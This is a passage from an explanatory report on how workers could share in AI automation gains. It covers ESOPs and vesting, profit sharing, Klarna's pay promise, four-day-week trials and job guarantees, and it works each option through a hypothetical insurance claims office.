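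On September 3, South Korea's Labour Ministry issued guidance that employers don't have to bargain over a demand for a fixed percentage of profit, and that unions can't normally strike for one, although the two sides may still agree to it. Samsung's workers had won their bonus by threatening such a strike, and unions at other companies had begun making similar demands. Kakao, which runs the country's largest messaging service, had its first strike in June over a demand for up to 15 percent of operating profit. Hyundai Motor's union, which is also in dispute with the company over robots, wanted up to 30 percent of consolidated profit.

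Few workers have as much leverage as Samsung's. The company accounts for about a quarter of South Korea's exports, and a strike would have delayed chip deliveries worldwide while prices were at a record high. The claims office's clerks have a weaker threat, because they would need to strike for 13 weeks to cancel out a year's gain from AI.

Bumki Son, an economist at Barclays, called the Korean deals almost "a free option for the workers", because labour law protects their jobs in a downturn and they receive a bonus in a boom. SK hynix can defer 3 percent of wages in a loss-making year, but this does little to address his objection because the amount is trivial beside a bonus of 700 million won. At the claims office, where the clerks' jobs are not protected, the same clause would defer $288,000 of wages in a bad year, most of what a 10 percent profit share pays in a good one.

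## Giving workers shares in the company

Shares in the company can keep rising in value after a worker leaves, whereas a profit share lasts at best until the end of the year in which the worker loses the job. Shares are one of the few ways the 40 displaced clerks could benefit from the software that replaced them, as long as the rules let them keep the shares.

### How an ESOP works

In the United States, the usual way to give workers shares is an ESOP, a trust that holds company shares for the staff. More than 6,400 companies have one, most of them private firms, according to *Employee Stock Ownership Plan (ESOP) Basics* from the National Center for Employee Ownership, a membership organisation. Owners mostly use ESOPs to sell the business when they leave.

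Suppose the owners of the claims office sell 10 percent of it to an ESOP some years before the software arrives. An independent appraiser first values the company, because the law forbids the trust to pay more than fair market value. At eight times its yearly profit of $1.8 million, the company is worth $14.4 million and the stake $1.44 million. The trust borrows that sum and pays the owners. Each year, the company gives the trust the money for its loan payments and deducts it from taxable profit. As the trust pays off the loan, it moves shares into individual accounts for the workers, usually in proportion to their pay. Once it has repaid the loan, each of the 200 clerks has an account worth $7,200.

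The company then installs the AI system, 40 clerks leave and profit rises to $3.3 million. If the appraiser still values the company at eight times profit, it is worth $26.4 million and the trust's stake is worth $2.64 million. The stake has gained $1.2 million, or $6,000 for each of the 200 clerks, provided the 40 who leave keep their shares.

A 10 percent profit share would pass on $150,000 a year from the same gain. The trust gains eight years' worth, $1.2 million, at once because the share price reflects the profits the appraiser expects in future. But if the insurers later push the price of a claim down to $22.92, profit falls back to $1.8 million and the $1.2 million disappears, including the part that belongs to clerks who have left and still hold shares.

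Clerks normally receive no money until they leave. A private company must then offer to buy their shares at the appraised value. Buying out 40 clerks with $13,200 each would cost $528,000, about a sixth of a year's profit. According to NCEO's *When Will I Be Paid?*, the law lets a company make workers who quit or lose their jobs wait up to six years after the plan year in which they left, and then pay them in instalments over five more. A clerk laid off in 2027 might get the first payment in 2033 and the last in 2038. The wait can be longer if the trust is still repaying its loan. Someone who needs to pay the rent while looking for work should therefore treat an ESOP account as retirement savings, and ask for severance as well.

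### What a displaced clerk keeps

Workers earn the right to their shares over time, which is called vesting, and American law allows two main schedules. With cliff vesting, a worker owns none of the shares at first and all of them after at most three years. With graded vesting, a worker owns 20 percent after two years and another 20 percent each year until the sixth. Workers who leave early forfeit their unvested shares, which plans commonly divide among the remaining members.

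Employers often lay off the newest staff first, and these workers have the fewest vested shares. The table shows the value of each clerk's account, assuming for simplicity that all 200 accounts started at the same size.

| Situation | Clerk who stays | Clerk who is laid off |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $7,200 | $7,200 |
| After AI, everyone fully vested | $13,200 | $13,200 |
| After AI, the 40 have three years' service and graded vesting | $15,180 | $5,280 |
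| After AI, the 40 have no vested shares | $16,500 | $0 |

In the last row, each clerk who stays is $9,300 better off, and $3,300 of that comes from former colleagues' accounts.

American tax law offers some protection against this. The IRS presumes that a retirement plan has partly terminated if the employer lays off at least 20 percent of its members within a plan year, and everyone affected then vests in full. The 20 percent benchmark is still accepted, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

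Forty clerks out of 200 is exactly 20 percent, just enough for the presumption of a partial termination to apply. Under the ruling in the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2007), the rate is the number of plan members laid off divided by the number at the start of the year plus any who joined during it. If one new clerk joins the plan that year, the rate falls to 19.9 percent and the presumption no longer applies. It also doesn't apply if the firm lays off 39 people and waits for one to resign. The IRS can still find a partial termination from the facts, and it counts related layoffs together even when they fall in different years, but the clerks would then have to argue for shares they might otherwise have had automatically. If the office shrinks only because the firm doesn't replace people who resign, the 20 percent rule probably won't help anyone, because voluntary departures don't count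 towards it.

Even a fully vested clerk can miss the gain, because the appraiser values the shares only once a year and the company can convert a departing clerk's account to cash. If the office converts the 40 accounts at the last valuation before the software raised profit, each displaced clerk leaves with $7,200 and none of the $6,000 gain.

How much each clerk gets also depends on the age of the plan. Suppose the trust was repaying its loan over ten years and the software arrived after three. The accounts would hold three tenths of the shares, worth about $3,800 per clerk after subtracting the $1 million still owed. The remaining shares would go to whoever worked there over the next seven years.

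A union could ask for a clause that fully vests a clerk's shares when the firm automates the job and values them a year or two later, once the saving shows up in profit. Full vesting costs the owners nothing if forfeited shares would otherwise have gone to other clerks. The 160 clerks who stay would bear the cost instead, and the union may be reluctant to ask for full vesting because they will still be voting members.

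### Share grants and ownership trusts

A company can also give shares to workers directly, and it can choose who gets them, unlike with an ESOP, which has to cover most full-time staff. Walmart grants shares to its store managers, and Bank of America used equity awards in 2024 as part of its effort to improve pay for about 97 percent of its workforce, according to a 2026 essay in Time. Displaced workers at a listed company can usually sell vested shares immediately, and workers who receive bonuses in shares at Samsung or SK hynix can sell them once any restrictions end. Unvested shares normally lapse when someone leaves, unless the grant makes an exception for layoffs. The 20 percent rule doesn't apply to these grants because it covers retirement plans. At a private firm like the claims office, the clerks would also need a written promise that the company will buy their shares, since probably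 nobody else would.

Unlike an ESOP, an employee ownership trust holds its shares permanently. It pays the staff a share of the profit, but NCEO notes that employees who leave never receive the shares or their value. Such trusts are common in Britain, where the best-known example is the John Lewis Partnership, with 80,000 employees. Few American states have laws on them, according to the US Department of Labor's *Types of Employee Ownership*, and they don't get the tax breaks that ESOPs do.

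If a trust of this kind held 10 percent of the claims office and paid out its full share of the profit, each of the 160 remaining clerks would get $2,063 a year, the same as under the 10 percent profit-sharing plan. The 40 who left would get nothing. The advantage over ordinary profit sharing is that the owners can't easily cancel the trust or sell its stake to an outside buyer, which matters a good deal to clerks who expect to stay.

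### Should workers own the machines that replace them?

In *Who owns the robots rules the world* (2015), the economist Richard Freeman makes the best-known argument for worker ownership in an age of automation. He imagines a machine that can do your job and bring in the same pay. If you own it, you keep your income and gain free time, but if somebody else owns it, they collect your old pay while you look for worse-paid work. Since the machine is the same in both cases, Freeman concludes that ownership determines whether a new technology helps or hurts the worker.

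Freeman considers two alternatives to worker ownership. Unions could bargain for part of the gain, but he thinks they have become too weak in most rich countries. Governments could tax the owners and redistribute the money, but ageing populations and tight budgets limit how much they can do. The remaining option is for workers to earn a substantial part of their income from capital. Freeman favours shares in their own employer, because firms that give workers a stake perform better on average. Louis Kelso, the lawyer who invented the ESOP, had the same worry about machines and wanted workers to have a "second income" from capital.

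In the claims office, yearly profit after AI is $3.3 million, so replacing one $60,000 salary would take 1.8 percent of the company, and replacing the salaries of all 40 displaced clerks would take 73 percent. If a tenth of the company were split equally among 200 people, each clerk would get $1,650 a year. Even if the 40 clerks owned the AI system outright and kept everything it saved after costs, they would get $37,500 each. That is well short of their old pay because the system costs money to run, unlike the machine in Freeman's thought experiment.

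Freeman (2018), in *Ownership when AI robots do more of the work*, supports more employee ownership and profit sharing, but argues that workers and citizens also need a stake in business as a whole, through pension funds, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds.

The 2026 versions of the argument mostly take that broader approach. In ImpactAlpha's interview *Joseph Blasi* (2026), the Rutgers researcher proposes state and federal funds that would borrow money, buy shares in AI companies and pay dividends, first to the people whose jobs AI has affected most. His model is Alaska's oil fund, which pays each resident between $1,000 and $3,000 a year. Blasi would also require the dominant AI companies to offer shares to all their employees. He thinks enthusiasts fixate on majority ownership, when a 3 percent ESOP at a company like ExxonMobil can be worth several hundred thousand dollars to the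 average employee. He is right that the value per worker matters more than the percentage, but this means employee ownership will do most for people who already work at very profitable companies, and the clerks do not.

### Risk and control

Workers who hold shares in their employer can lose wages and savings at the same time. In an essay for the think tank American Compass, Jack Moriarty, who runs the Lafayette Square Institute, responds that workers make no down payment on an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), and that ESOP companies are more likely to offer a second, diversified retirement plan than other companies are to offer any plan at all. The Department of Labor also treats a second plan as the sensible safeguard. The legal safeguard comes late, since workers can move a quarter of their shares into other investments only once they are 55 and have been in the plan for ten years.

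Moriarty's answer works when the shares really are an extra, but it leaves a risk that matters a lot with automation. The shares gain value if the employer automates successfully, while if a rival installs better software and takes the insurers' business, the clerks lose their jobs and their shares fall for the same reason. A fund that owned many companies, including the rival, would protect them against their shares falling when they lose their jobs.

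The other common objection is that worker-owners seldom have any control. The board appoints the ESOP's trustee, who normally votes the shares. Workers in a private company vote only on major events such as a merger, and have no right to see the appraiser's report or the company's accounts. In ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth* (2026), Delilah Rothenberg, who leads the nonprofit Predistribution Initiative, argues that national wealth funds would likewise pay people modest sums without shifting power. She proposes that operators of driverless cars pay part of their fares, provisionally about 15 percent, into a trust governed by the drivers they displace.

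Even with control, the clerks might not save the jobs. Suppose they could vote on the AI system, knowing that it would add $6,000 to everyone's account and that one in five of them would be laid off, but not which ones. A clerk who cared only about the money should vote yes if losing the job would cost less than $30,000, or half a year's pay. A clerk with good prospects elsewhere might vote yes, but one aged 58 probably shouldn't. If they knew that the 40 newest clerks would be laid off, the other 160 could vote yes, gain $6,000 each and keep their jobs.

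The little evidence available suggests that worker-owners don't resist automation. The 2024 study *Are Employee-Owned Firms Luddites?*, which Moriarty cites, found that American manufacturers with broad employee ownership were more likely than others to adopt robots. Plants that adopted robots later hired more people, whether or not the workers owned shares.

### What the evidence shows

Employee-owned firms perform slightly better than others. *Employee ownership and firm performance* (O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé, 2016), the largest summary, combined 102 samples covering 56,984 firms. It found an average correlation of 0.04 between employee ownership and performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.02 in American studies and 0.06 elsewhere. The percentage of the company that employees owned made no clear difference.

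O'Boyle and his co-authors suggest, as an illustration, that a firm with $1 million in profit could gain $40,000. I don't think that follows. A correlation of 0.04 means that differences in ownership account for less than a fifth of 1 percent of the variation in performance between firms, not that ownership raises profit by 4 percent. They also report that performance was 32 percent higher after firms introduced employee ownership, but that comparison doesn't adjust for other factors, and they warn readers to be careful with it.

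*Employee Share Ownership, Management Practices, and Labor Productivity*, a study of US Census data, has a larger estimate. According to the Rutgers summary, adopting an ESOP was associated with a 5.6 to 6.7 percent rise in labour productivity. NCEO explains that the study covers about 600 workplaces that adopted an ESOP and adjusts for management practices, size, equipment and industry trends. At the claims office, a 5.6 percent gain would save the remaining clerks about 15,300 hours a year, worth some $510,000. In the same study, an extra $100,000 of ESOP assets per worker was associated with about 26 percent higher productivity. I would not use that figure to guide policy, because higher productivity makes a company's shares more valuable, so the causation could easily run the other way.

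As with voluntary profit sharing, the effect of these plans is hard to measure because companies choose whether and when to set one up. NCEO, which is sympathetic to employee ownership, acknowledges that ESOP firms may do better because only solid companies can become ESOPs. A lender won't finance the purchase unless it expects steady profits. Some American companies owned entirely by their ESOPs also pay no federal income tax, which raises their after-tax profits even if nobody works better. Comparing adopters with similar firms before and after adoption removes only some of this bias, and none of these studies examined a compulsory scheme, unlike the French study by Nimier-David and colleagues.

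The reason for setting up an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) seems to matter more than its size. *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership* (Kim and Ouimet, 2014) found that small ESOPs, with less than 5 percent of the shares, benefited both workers and shareholders at firms with a moderate number of employees. Large ESOPs raised productivity and pay in some cases, but the average effect was small. Companies had often set them up for reasons other than motivating workers, such as saving cash by paying in shares or fending off a takeover. An ESOP that replaces part of workers' cash pay is therefore a poor model for sharing the gains from AI, even if it gives them more of the company.

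The findings look better for workers. In a pandemic survey summarised by NCEO, ESOP companies were three to four times as likely as others to keep their staff, and 26.9 percent of them cut pay, compared with 57.3 percent of the others. A 2018 study found that ESOP members had more than twice the average American's retirement savings, and that this was also true of people earning under $26,000 a year. However, an association of employee-owned companies supported that study, and people who stay long enough to build up an ESOP account have probably had steadier careers than most. In earlier work, Freeman and colleagues surveyed 41,206 employees at 14 firms and linked share ownership to more involvement in decisions. *Sharing Ownership via Employee Stock Ownership* (Sesil, Kruse and Blasi, 2001) reviewed more than 50 studies and concluded that outcomes were better on average, though ownership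 alone doesn't guarantee better outcomes.

I find the job-security evidence fairly persuasive for recessions, but it is much less relevant to jobs automated by software. A company that keeps its workers through a bad year expects to need them again, but the claims office doesn't expect to need its 40 surplus clerks.

### United Airlines

The best-known failure of employee ownership, at United Airlines, began as an attempt to rescue the company after it lost $1.3 billion from 1991 to 1993. Its pilots had been trying to buy it since 1987. In July 1994, shareholders agreed to sell 55 percent of the parent company to its employees in return for $4.9 billion in wage and benefit concessions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *If United Succeeds, Others May Follow*. About 59,000 of the 79,000 employees took part, giving up an average of $83,000 each in pay and benefits.

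Under the terms described in *United Airlines* (Kochan 1999), pilots and machinists took pay cuts of roughly 12 to 15 percent for six years, and non-union staff took 8.25 percent. The company guaranteed their jobs for the same six years. The pilots' union, the machinists' union and the non-union staff each appointed one of the 12 directors. The flight attendants refused to join the plan. Non-union staff had no representative in the negotiations, and some complained that the plan had been forced on them.

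United's employee ownership plan seemed to work for a few years. Profits and the share price rose, and the company kept its promise on jobs. But rivals' profits rose too, and an analysis that Kochan cites attributed 90 percent of United's improvement to four causes: the pay cuts, the plan's tax benefits, growing demand for air travel, and savings from regional jets and the low-cost shuttle service. There was little sign that ownership changed how people worked. In the first half of 1998, United ranked ninth of ten big American airlines for punctuality and last for baggage handling.

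Relations between managers and unions at United soon became bad again. The investment bankers who designed the deal had concentrated on the finances, and nobody had settled how the two sides would work together afterwards. When profits recovered, a formula in the agreement paid large bonuses to the top 600 executives. Pilots then voted four to one against a modest raise. They eventually won raises of 5 percent in each of the next two years and a promise to restore their old pay in 2000.

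The unions had some real power. Airline Business reported that they blocked the chosen successor to the chief executive, and that their own candidate was in charge during a failed attempt to merge with US Airways. As losses began, the company gave in to demands for higher wages, first from the pilots and then from the machinists. The attacks of September 11, 2001 followed, and United filed for bankruptcy in December 2002. In March 2003, the trustee sold enough shares to take the employees' stake below 20 percent, which ended the unions' special rights. By then the shares were worth a fraction of their 1994 value.

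Many analysts blamed union control for United's troubles. NCEO's *United's Bankruptcy Flirtation and Employee Ownership* instead blames the plan's unusual design: both sides knew it was temporary, flight attendants were not owners, and management stopped involving employees in decisions after a successful first year. NCEO has an interest in that conclusion, but the industry's history supports part of it. Nine major American airlines had lost more than $12 billion combined before the buyout, and most large carriers were in serious trouble after 2001 even though their staff did not own a majority of them.

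United is very good evidence of what can happen to workers who buy their company's shares with their wages, though it is poor evidence that employee ownership ruins companies. An employer installing AI might well offer its clerks a similar deal, with a stake in the software's success in return for lower pay. At the claims office, a 10 percent pay cut would cost each clerk $6,000 a year. The $13,200 in a clerk's ESOP account would make up for just over two years of that cut, and only if the company was still worth eight times its profit when the clerk left.

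## Raising base pay or shortening the working week

Workers who take their part of the gain in shares can lose it when the share price falls, as United's employees did. A higher salary or a shorter week is harder for an employer to take back, because staff notice a pay cut or a return to longer hours immediately. This makes the promise to share the gain easier to believe, but more expensive for the employer if the gain fades. Higher pay and shorter hours also need no yearly formula, so nobody has to keep timing claims or arguing over what counts as profit.

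### A permanent raise

Suppose the claims office cuts 40 jobs and gives the other 160 clerks half of the $1.5 million net gain as a raise. The raise totals $750,000 a year, or about $4,690 each, which is 7.8 percent of salary. In the first year it costs the owners the same as a bonus of that size. The two differ once the insurers push the price of a claim down to $22.92. Profit before the raise then falls back to $1.8 million, but the office still owes the extra $750,000 a year. If the price falls after two years, the owners will have gained $1.5 million by then, and two more years of paying the raise will use it up.

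Owners who expect a raise to outlast the gain will offer a smaller raise than bonus. If they expect competition to eliminate the gain after three years and they plan ten years ahead, half of three years' gain is $2.25 million. That would give each clerk a bonus of $4,690 a year for three years, or a raise of about $1,400 a year for ten years.

An employer can still undo a raise slowly by freezing pay. With inflation at 3 percent, a freeze of two and a half years would wipe out the 7.8 percent. A union therefore has to keep comparing pay with other employers', as it would with a gainsharing bonus. It should also attach the raise to the job's pay scale so that new hires get it too. If only current clerks got the raise and 30 of them left each year, the owners would soon be paying most of the staff the old rate.

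### Klarna's promise

The best-known company to promise that AI savings would go into pay is Klarna, a Swedish firm that lets shoppers pay in instalments. By December 2024 it had not hired for a year, and its staff had shrunk by 22 percent to 3,500, mostly because people left. Fortune (2024) reported that the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, won employees over by promising them a chunk of any productivity gains from AI in their pay. Tech.co's *Klarna Boss Says He Can Operate on Half of His Staff* quotes him telling staff that the result would be "less total labor cost, higher cost per individual."

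According to Shibu (2025), in *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay*, Klarna's headcount fell from about 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025, while average pay rose by nearly 60 percent. Those figures imply that the total pay bill fell by about 16 percent. But Fortune (2026) reported in February that Siemiatkowski put the pay rise at nearly 50 percent, and HRreview's *AI halved Klarna workforce without layoffs, says chief* gives a starting headcount of 7,400 and a pay bill that he expected to stay flat.

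Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose 40 of the 200 claims clerks earn $45,000 and the other 160 earn $63,750, for an average of $60,000. If the 40 leave, the average rises by about 6 percent, but the remaining clerks earn the same as before.

The same effect could explain some, all or none of the increase at Klarna, depending on who left. The table uses Shibu's figures, including the 60 percent rise in average pay, and assumes for simplicity that nobody joined. The last column shows how much of the leavers' former pay went to the people who stayed.

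| Leavers' pay, compared with the company average in 2022 | Raise for those who stayed | Part of the saved wages passed on |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 60% | two thirds |
| 15% lower | 41% | about 60% |
| 30% lower | 26% | about half |
| Two thirds lower | none | none |

The last row is hard to believe, because the leavers would have earned only about a fifth as much as those who stayed. The first is also unlikely, because Siemiatkowski expected the deepest cuts in customer service and marketing, and customer service usually pays much less than engineering. If the leavers earned 30 percent less than average, the others got a raise of 26 percent over three years, and about 9 points of that would have come from ordinary raises of 3 percent a year. That would still be generous compared with the Danish chatbot users, almost none of whom had seen any change in pay. Klarna could settle the question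 by publishing the average pay of people who worked there in both 2022 and 2025, and a union that negotiates a similar promise should ask for that figure instead of the company average.

The promise also left out many of the people whose work the software took over. In February 2024, Klarna announced that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. But Klarna outsources that work, as Fortune noted in August 2024, so the agents were on other companies' payrolls and did not benefit from a raise at Klarna. Similarly, if clerks at the claims office used their freed hours to take over an agency's work, a raise for the clerks would not help the agency's workers.

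Klarna could easily afford the higher salaries while it was growing. It reports that its revenue rose 104 percent between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025 while its operating expenses fell 8 percent. In August 2026 it lowered its forecast and its shares plunged (Pizzolato, 2026, *Klarna announces exec departures, lowers outlook*). Unlike a profit share, the higher salaries don't shrink in a bad year.

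### What shorter hours cost the claims office

The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that when people imagine AI reducing work, they think first of unemployment, although the same reduction could come as a shorter week or a longer retirement. In Lichtenberg (2026), *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, he treats 40 percent unemployment and a three-day week as the same thing. He is right about the hours, since the 40 surplus jobs at the claims office equal one day in five for each of its 200 clerks. But layoffs would cost the 40 clerks $2.4 million a year in wages, while a four-day week on full pay would cost the owners that sum.

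A shorter working week shares the gains with workers when they keep full pay. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week*, a study plan, distinguishes this arrangement from part-time work, where pay falls with hours, and from compressed schedules, where people work the same hours in fewer days. The usual model is 100–80–100, meaning full pay for 80 percent of the hours and 100 percent of the previous output. The claims office fits this model because its 200 clerks can still settle all 720,000 claims when their hours fall from 1,800 to 1,440 a year, or from 40 to 32 a week. Their hourly pay rises from $33.33 to $41.67. The owners' profit falls by $0.9 million because they also have to pay for the software.

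| Clerks | Hours a year each | Equivalent week | Change in the owners' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,440 | 32 hours | −$0.9 million |
| 185 | 1,557 | 34.6 hours | none |
| 173 | 1,665 | 37 hours | +$0.72 million |
| 160 | 1,800 | 40 hours | +$1.5 million |

The office can shrink to 185 clerks, the number at which it breaks even, without laying anyone off. If it didn't replace the 30 or so who resign each year, it would have 185 after six months and could then start hiring again. Profit in the first year would be about $225,000 lower than before the software.

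Giving the whole gain to 160 clerks as a $9,375 raise costs the owners exactly as much as keeping 185 clerks on a shorter week. With the shorter week, each clerk gets 243 hours off, worth about $8,100 at the old wage, and 25 more people keep their jobs. Clerks who feel their jobs are safe may well prefer the raise, but the newest 40 should prefer the shorter week, since most of them would keep their jobs.

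Campaigners often describe the four-day week as free for the employer, and it can be when staff make up the hours by wasting less time. New Labor Forum's *The Four-Day Workweek* recounts how Andrew Barnes, who ran the New Zealand finance company Perpetual Guardian, offered his staff a 32-hour week on full pay in 2018 if they got through as much work as before. They did, so the shorter week cost the company nothing. The claims office, however, bought its saved time from a software vendor, and keeping output level doesn't bring in extra money to pay for the software.

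Other savings could cover part of the cost. If replacing a clerk costs $15,000, a shorter week that prevented all 30 resignations a year would save $450,000, half of the $0.9 million the owners lose by keeping all 200 clerks. Better-rested clerks might also work faster. The office would recover the full $0.9 million if they settled each claim in 0.374 hours instead of 0.4 and the insurers sent 50,000 more claims a year.

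### What the trials found

*Work time reduction via a four-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being* (Fan, 2025) reports the largest trial of the 100–80–100 model, which covered 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. Each organisation spent about eight weeks reorganising its work, mostly by cutting unnecessary meetings and similar tasks, and then ran the shorter week for six months. Employees answered the same survey before the trial and at the end of it, as did employees at 12 companies that had shown interest in the trial but didn't take part.

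Average working hours in the trial fell from 39 a week to just over 34, according to The Fiji Times' *'How we think about the future'*. A full day off would have cut nearly eight hours, but people worked only about five fewer. This 13 percent cut is very close to the one in the 185-clerk version at the claims office, so the trial is better evidence for that version than for a true 32-hour week.

*Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health* (Dolan, 2025) reports that burnout fell and job satisfaction, mental health and physical health improved in the trial, while none of these changed at the 12 comparison companies. Employees who cut their hours most reported the biggest improvements. The researchers traced most of the effect to better sleep, less fatigue and people's sense that they were doing their jobs well. The improvements were still there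 after a year. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* reviews experiments with shorter hours on full pay. Nine of the 11 results on mental health were positive, and none of the studies found significant harm.

The trial offers much weaker evidence on whether output held up, which managers will want to know. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* reports that the researchers did not analyse company-wide productivity. More than 90 percent of the companies kept the shorter week, which suggests their managers were satisfied. Fan told Dolan that revenue, resignations and sick days had improved at companies in the trials, but that nobody had yet adjusted those figures for the season or for existing trends.

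The companies volunteered, so they presumably expected the shorter week to work. Most were in professional services or the non-profit sector, where there are usually meetings to cut. Their results can't show what would happen at a company that doubted it could manage, or at one like the claims office, where the clerks spend most of the day on claims. The 12 comparison companies don't solve this, because they had considered a shorter week and decided against it, perhaps for reasons that also affected their staff's well-being. Employees may also have given favourable answers because they hoped to keep the day off.

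The journal's reviewers made several of these points. The journal rejected an earlier version of the paper in March 2024, when the study had no comparison group, and reconsidered after the researchers appealed. One reviewer wrote that the results were probably an upper bound on the true effect. Another doubted that working smarter could make up for eight lost hours and asked whether the companies had hired more people. That question matters to the claims office because extra hiring would be a cost of the shorter week that a survey of well-being wouldn't measure.

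The same problem is more obvious in earlier trials. *AI will not give you Fridays off* (Schawbel, 2026) describes a trial with 33 businesses, where revenue was 38 percent higher than in the same months a year earlier. An extra day off can't plausibly explain that increase, so these companies were probably already growing quickly.

### Linking the shorter week to AI

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed using AI's gains to shorten the working week. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week*, it wants governments and employers to encourage temporary pilots of a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, as long as the pilots "hold output and service levels constant." A successful pilot could become permanent or turn into extra paid leave. The plan also suggests "benefits bonuses" that would pass part of the efficiency gains to staff, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI proposes four-day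 workweek to share AI productivity gains* (2026).

The claims office would pass that test even though its owners would be $0.9 million a year worse off, because the condition leaves out the cost of the AI. If they cut 40 jobs instead, they would gain $1.5 million a year. To make the 32-hour week as profitable as layoffs, a government would have to pay them $2.4 million a year, or $12,000 per clerk. Pilot results would be much more useful to other employers if they included the cost of the software as well as output.

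OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and it has not yet funded a pilot of shorter hours. In August it awarded $1 million in grants to 14 projects, listed in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The closest to such a pilot is a study by the Centre for European Policy Studies of how AI's gains are divided among workers, firms and countries in Europe.

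Some companies have shortened the working week on their own initiative. Convictional, a software startup with 12 employees, moved to a 32-hour week on full pay in June 2025. Axios' *The four-day workweek gets a new booster* (2025) reports that its chief executive, Roger Kirkness, credited AI, which speeds up writing code, and wanted people rested for the thinking that AI doesn't speed up. AFAS, a Dutch software company with 13,000 customers, closes on Fridays except for customer support and pays staff for five days. Its chief executive, Bas van der Veldt, says in WdKA's *Dutch Software Firm Shifts to Four-Day Weeks for Five Days' Pay* that higher profits usually go to owners rather than workers, and that he wanted to change this.

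The employer made the decision in both cases, so neither shows what a union could win from a reluctant employer. Software companies can also sell the same product to more customers without working more hours, while the claims office earns money only when a clerk settles a claim. Axios reports that larger firms find the change harder and that companies tend to prefer layoffs because investors like them.

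Without an agreement, the time saved usually goes to more work. Schawbel, who has studied the four-day week for seven years, says the average American working week fell only from 38 hours in 1950 to 34 today, despite computers and the internet. Unions NSW's *AI fails to reduce workloads as unpaid overtime becomes further entrenched* (2026) reports a survey of Australian workers in which more than three quarters said that AI had not reduced their workload, and one in eight were doing more unpaid overtime since it arrived. A union federation ran the survey, but Danish workers also reported moving their saved time to other tasks.

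A law could shorten the week for everyone at once. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano reintroduced a bill that would lower the US overtime threshold from 40 hours a week to 32, in steps over four years. Employers could not cut weekly pay or benefits in response (Sataua, 2026, *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers*). Juliet Schor, a co-author of the Nature Human Behaviour paper and one of the idea's main academic supporters, estimates that AI could let 35 million American workers move to a 32-hour week within a decade. She also made the case to a Senate committee (Schor, 2025).

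The bill would change the claims office's choice. If 160 clerks kept working 40 hours, eight hours a week would be overtime. Because weekly pay can't fall, the hourly rate would be $41.67 and the overtime rate $62.50, so the office would owe $3.6 million a year in overtime. Keeping the other 40 clerks on a 32-hour week would cost $2.4 million, so the owners would do better to cut nobody. They would still be $0.9 million worse off than before the software, but so would any American rival with the same costs, and raising the price by $1.25 a claim would cover the loss. Insurers could avoid that increase by sending their claims to a country without such a law. The bill is a long way from passing, and Axios judged an earlier version unlikely to get far in Congress.

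## Providing for workers whose jobs disappear

A shorter week spreads the remaining work over more people. If the claims office keeps a 40-hour week after installing the AI system, it has 40 more clerks than it needs, and most ways of sharing the gain pay nothing to clerks who lose their jobs. Suppose the office pays out half of its $1.5 million net gain as a bonus. The $750,000 would be $3,750 each for all 200 clerks, or about $4,690 each for the 160 who stay, who would get about $940 more because 40 colleagues had left. Any company shares the 40 keep when they leave would help them, though they might wait years for the money.

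An employer can promise to lay nobody off and let the workforce shrink as people resign or retire. It can also retrain people, move them to other jobs, pay them severance, or put part of the savings into an automation fund. Most agreements combine some of these measures.

### Waiting for people to resign

Kaiser Steel's no-layoff guarantee cost the company very little because enough people left on their own. The claims office could make a similar guarantee. About 30 clerks leave each year, so the 40 surplus jobs would disappear in 16 months without layoffs. Until then, the office would pay clerks it didn't need about $1.5 million in the first year and $0.1 million in the second. The guarantee would cost the owners a one-time $1.6 million, slightly more than a year's net gain.

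For the same money, they could offer $40,000 to each of the first 40 clerks who volunteered to leave on the day the system started. Most volunteers would have another job lined up or be near retirement, so the people who left would be those with the least to lose. The office might also lose some of its best clerks, who would find new jobs most easily.

A job guarantee can pay for itself. If the clerks help improve the system only because they know their jobs are safe, the $1.2 million a year their help adds covers the cost of the guarantee in 16 months.

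These figures hold only if people keep resigning at the old rate, which is doubtful when rival contractors are installing the same software and have stopped hiring. If only 15 clerks left each year, the surplus would last 32 months and cost $3.2 million. A guarantee costs the firm least in a good job market, when workers need it least. It also does not help the people who would have applied for those 40 jobs.

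### Hyundai and the Atlas robots

The biggest recent dispute over a job guarantee was at Hyundai Motor in South Korea. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas, and plans to use Atlas at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028 and in other factories later. In January 2026, the union declared that Hyundai could not deploy any robots without its agreement. The Korea Times (2026) estimated that one Atlas costs up to 14 million won ($9,500) a year to maintain, far less than a worker's pay.

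By June, job security had become part of the annual wage talks. The union wanted guaranteed employment as AI arrived and a bonus equal to 30 percent of the previous year's net profit (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). The bonus would total more than 3 trillion won, or about 75 million won for each of the union's roughly 40,000 members. More than 86 percent of members voted to strike.

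From July 13 to August 21, the union held 15 strikes totaling 60 hours, ending with its first full-day strike in ten years. Industry sources estimated that Hyundai lost production of 55,200 vehicles, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal*. Estimates of lost sales range from just over 1 trillion won to more than 2.3 trillion won.

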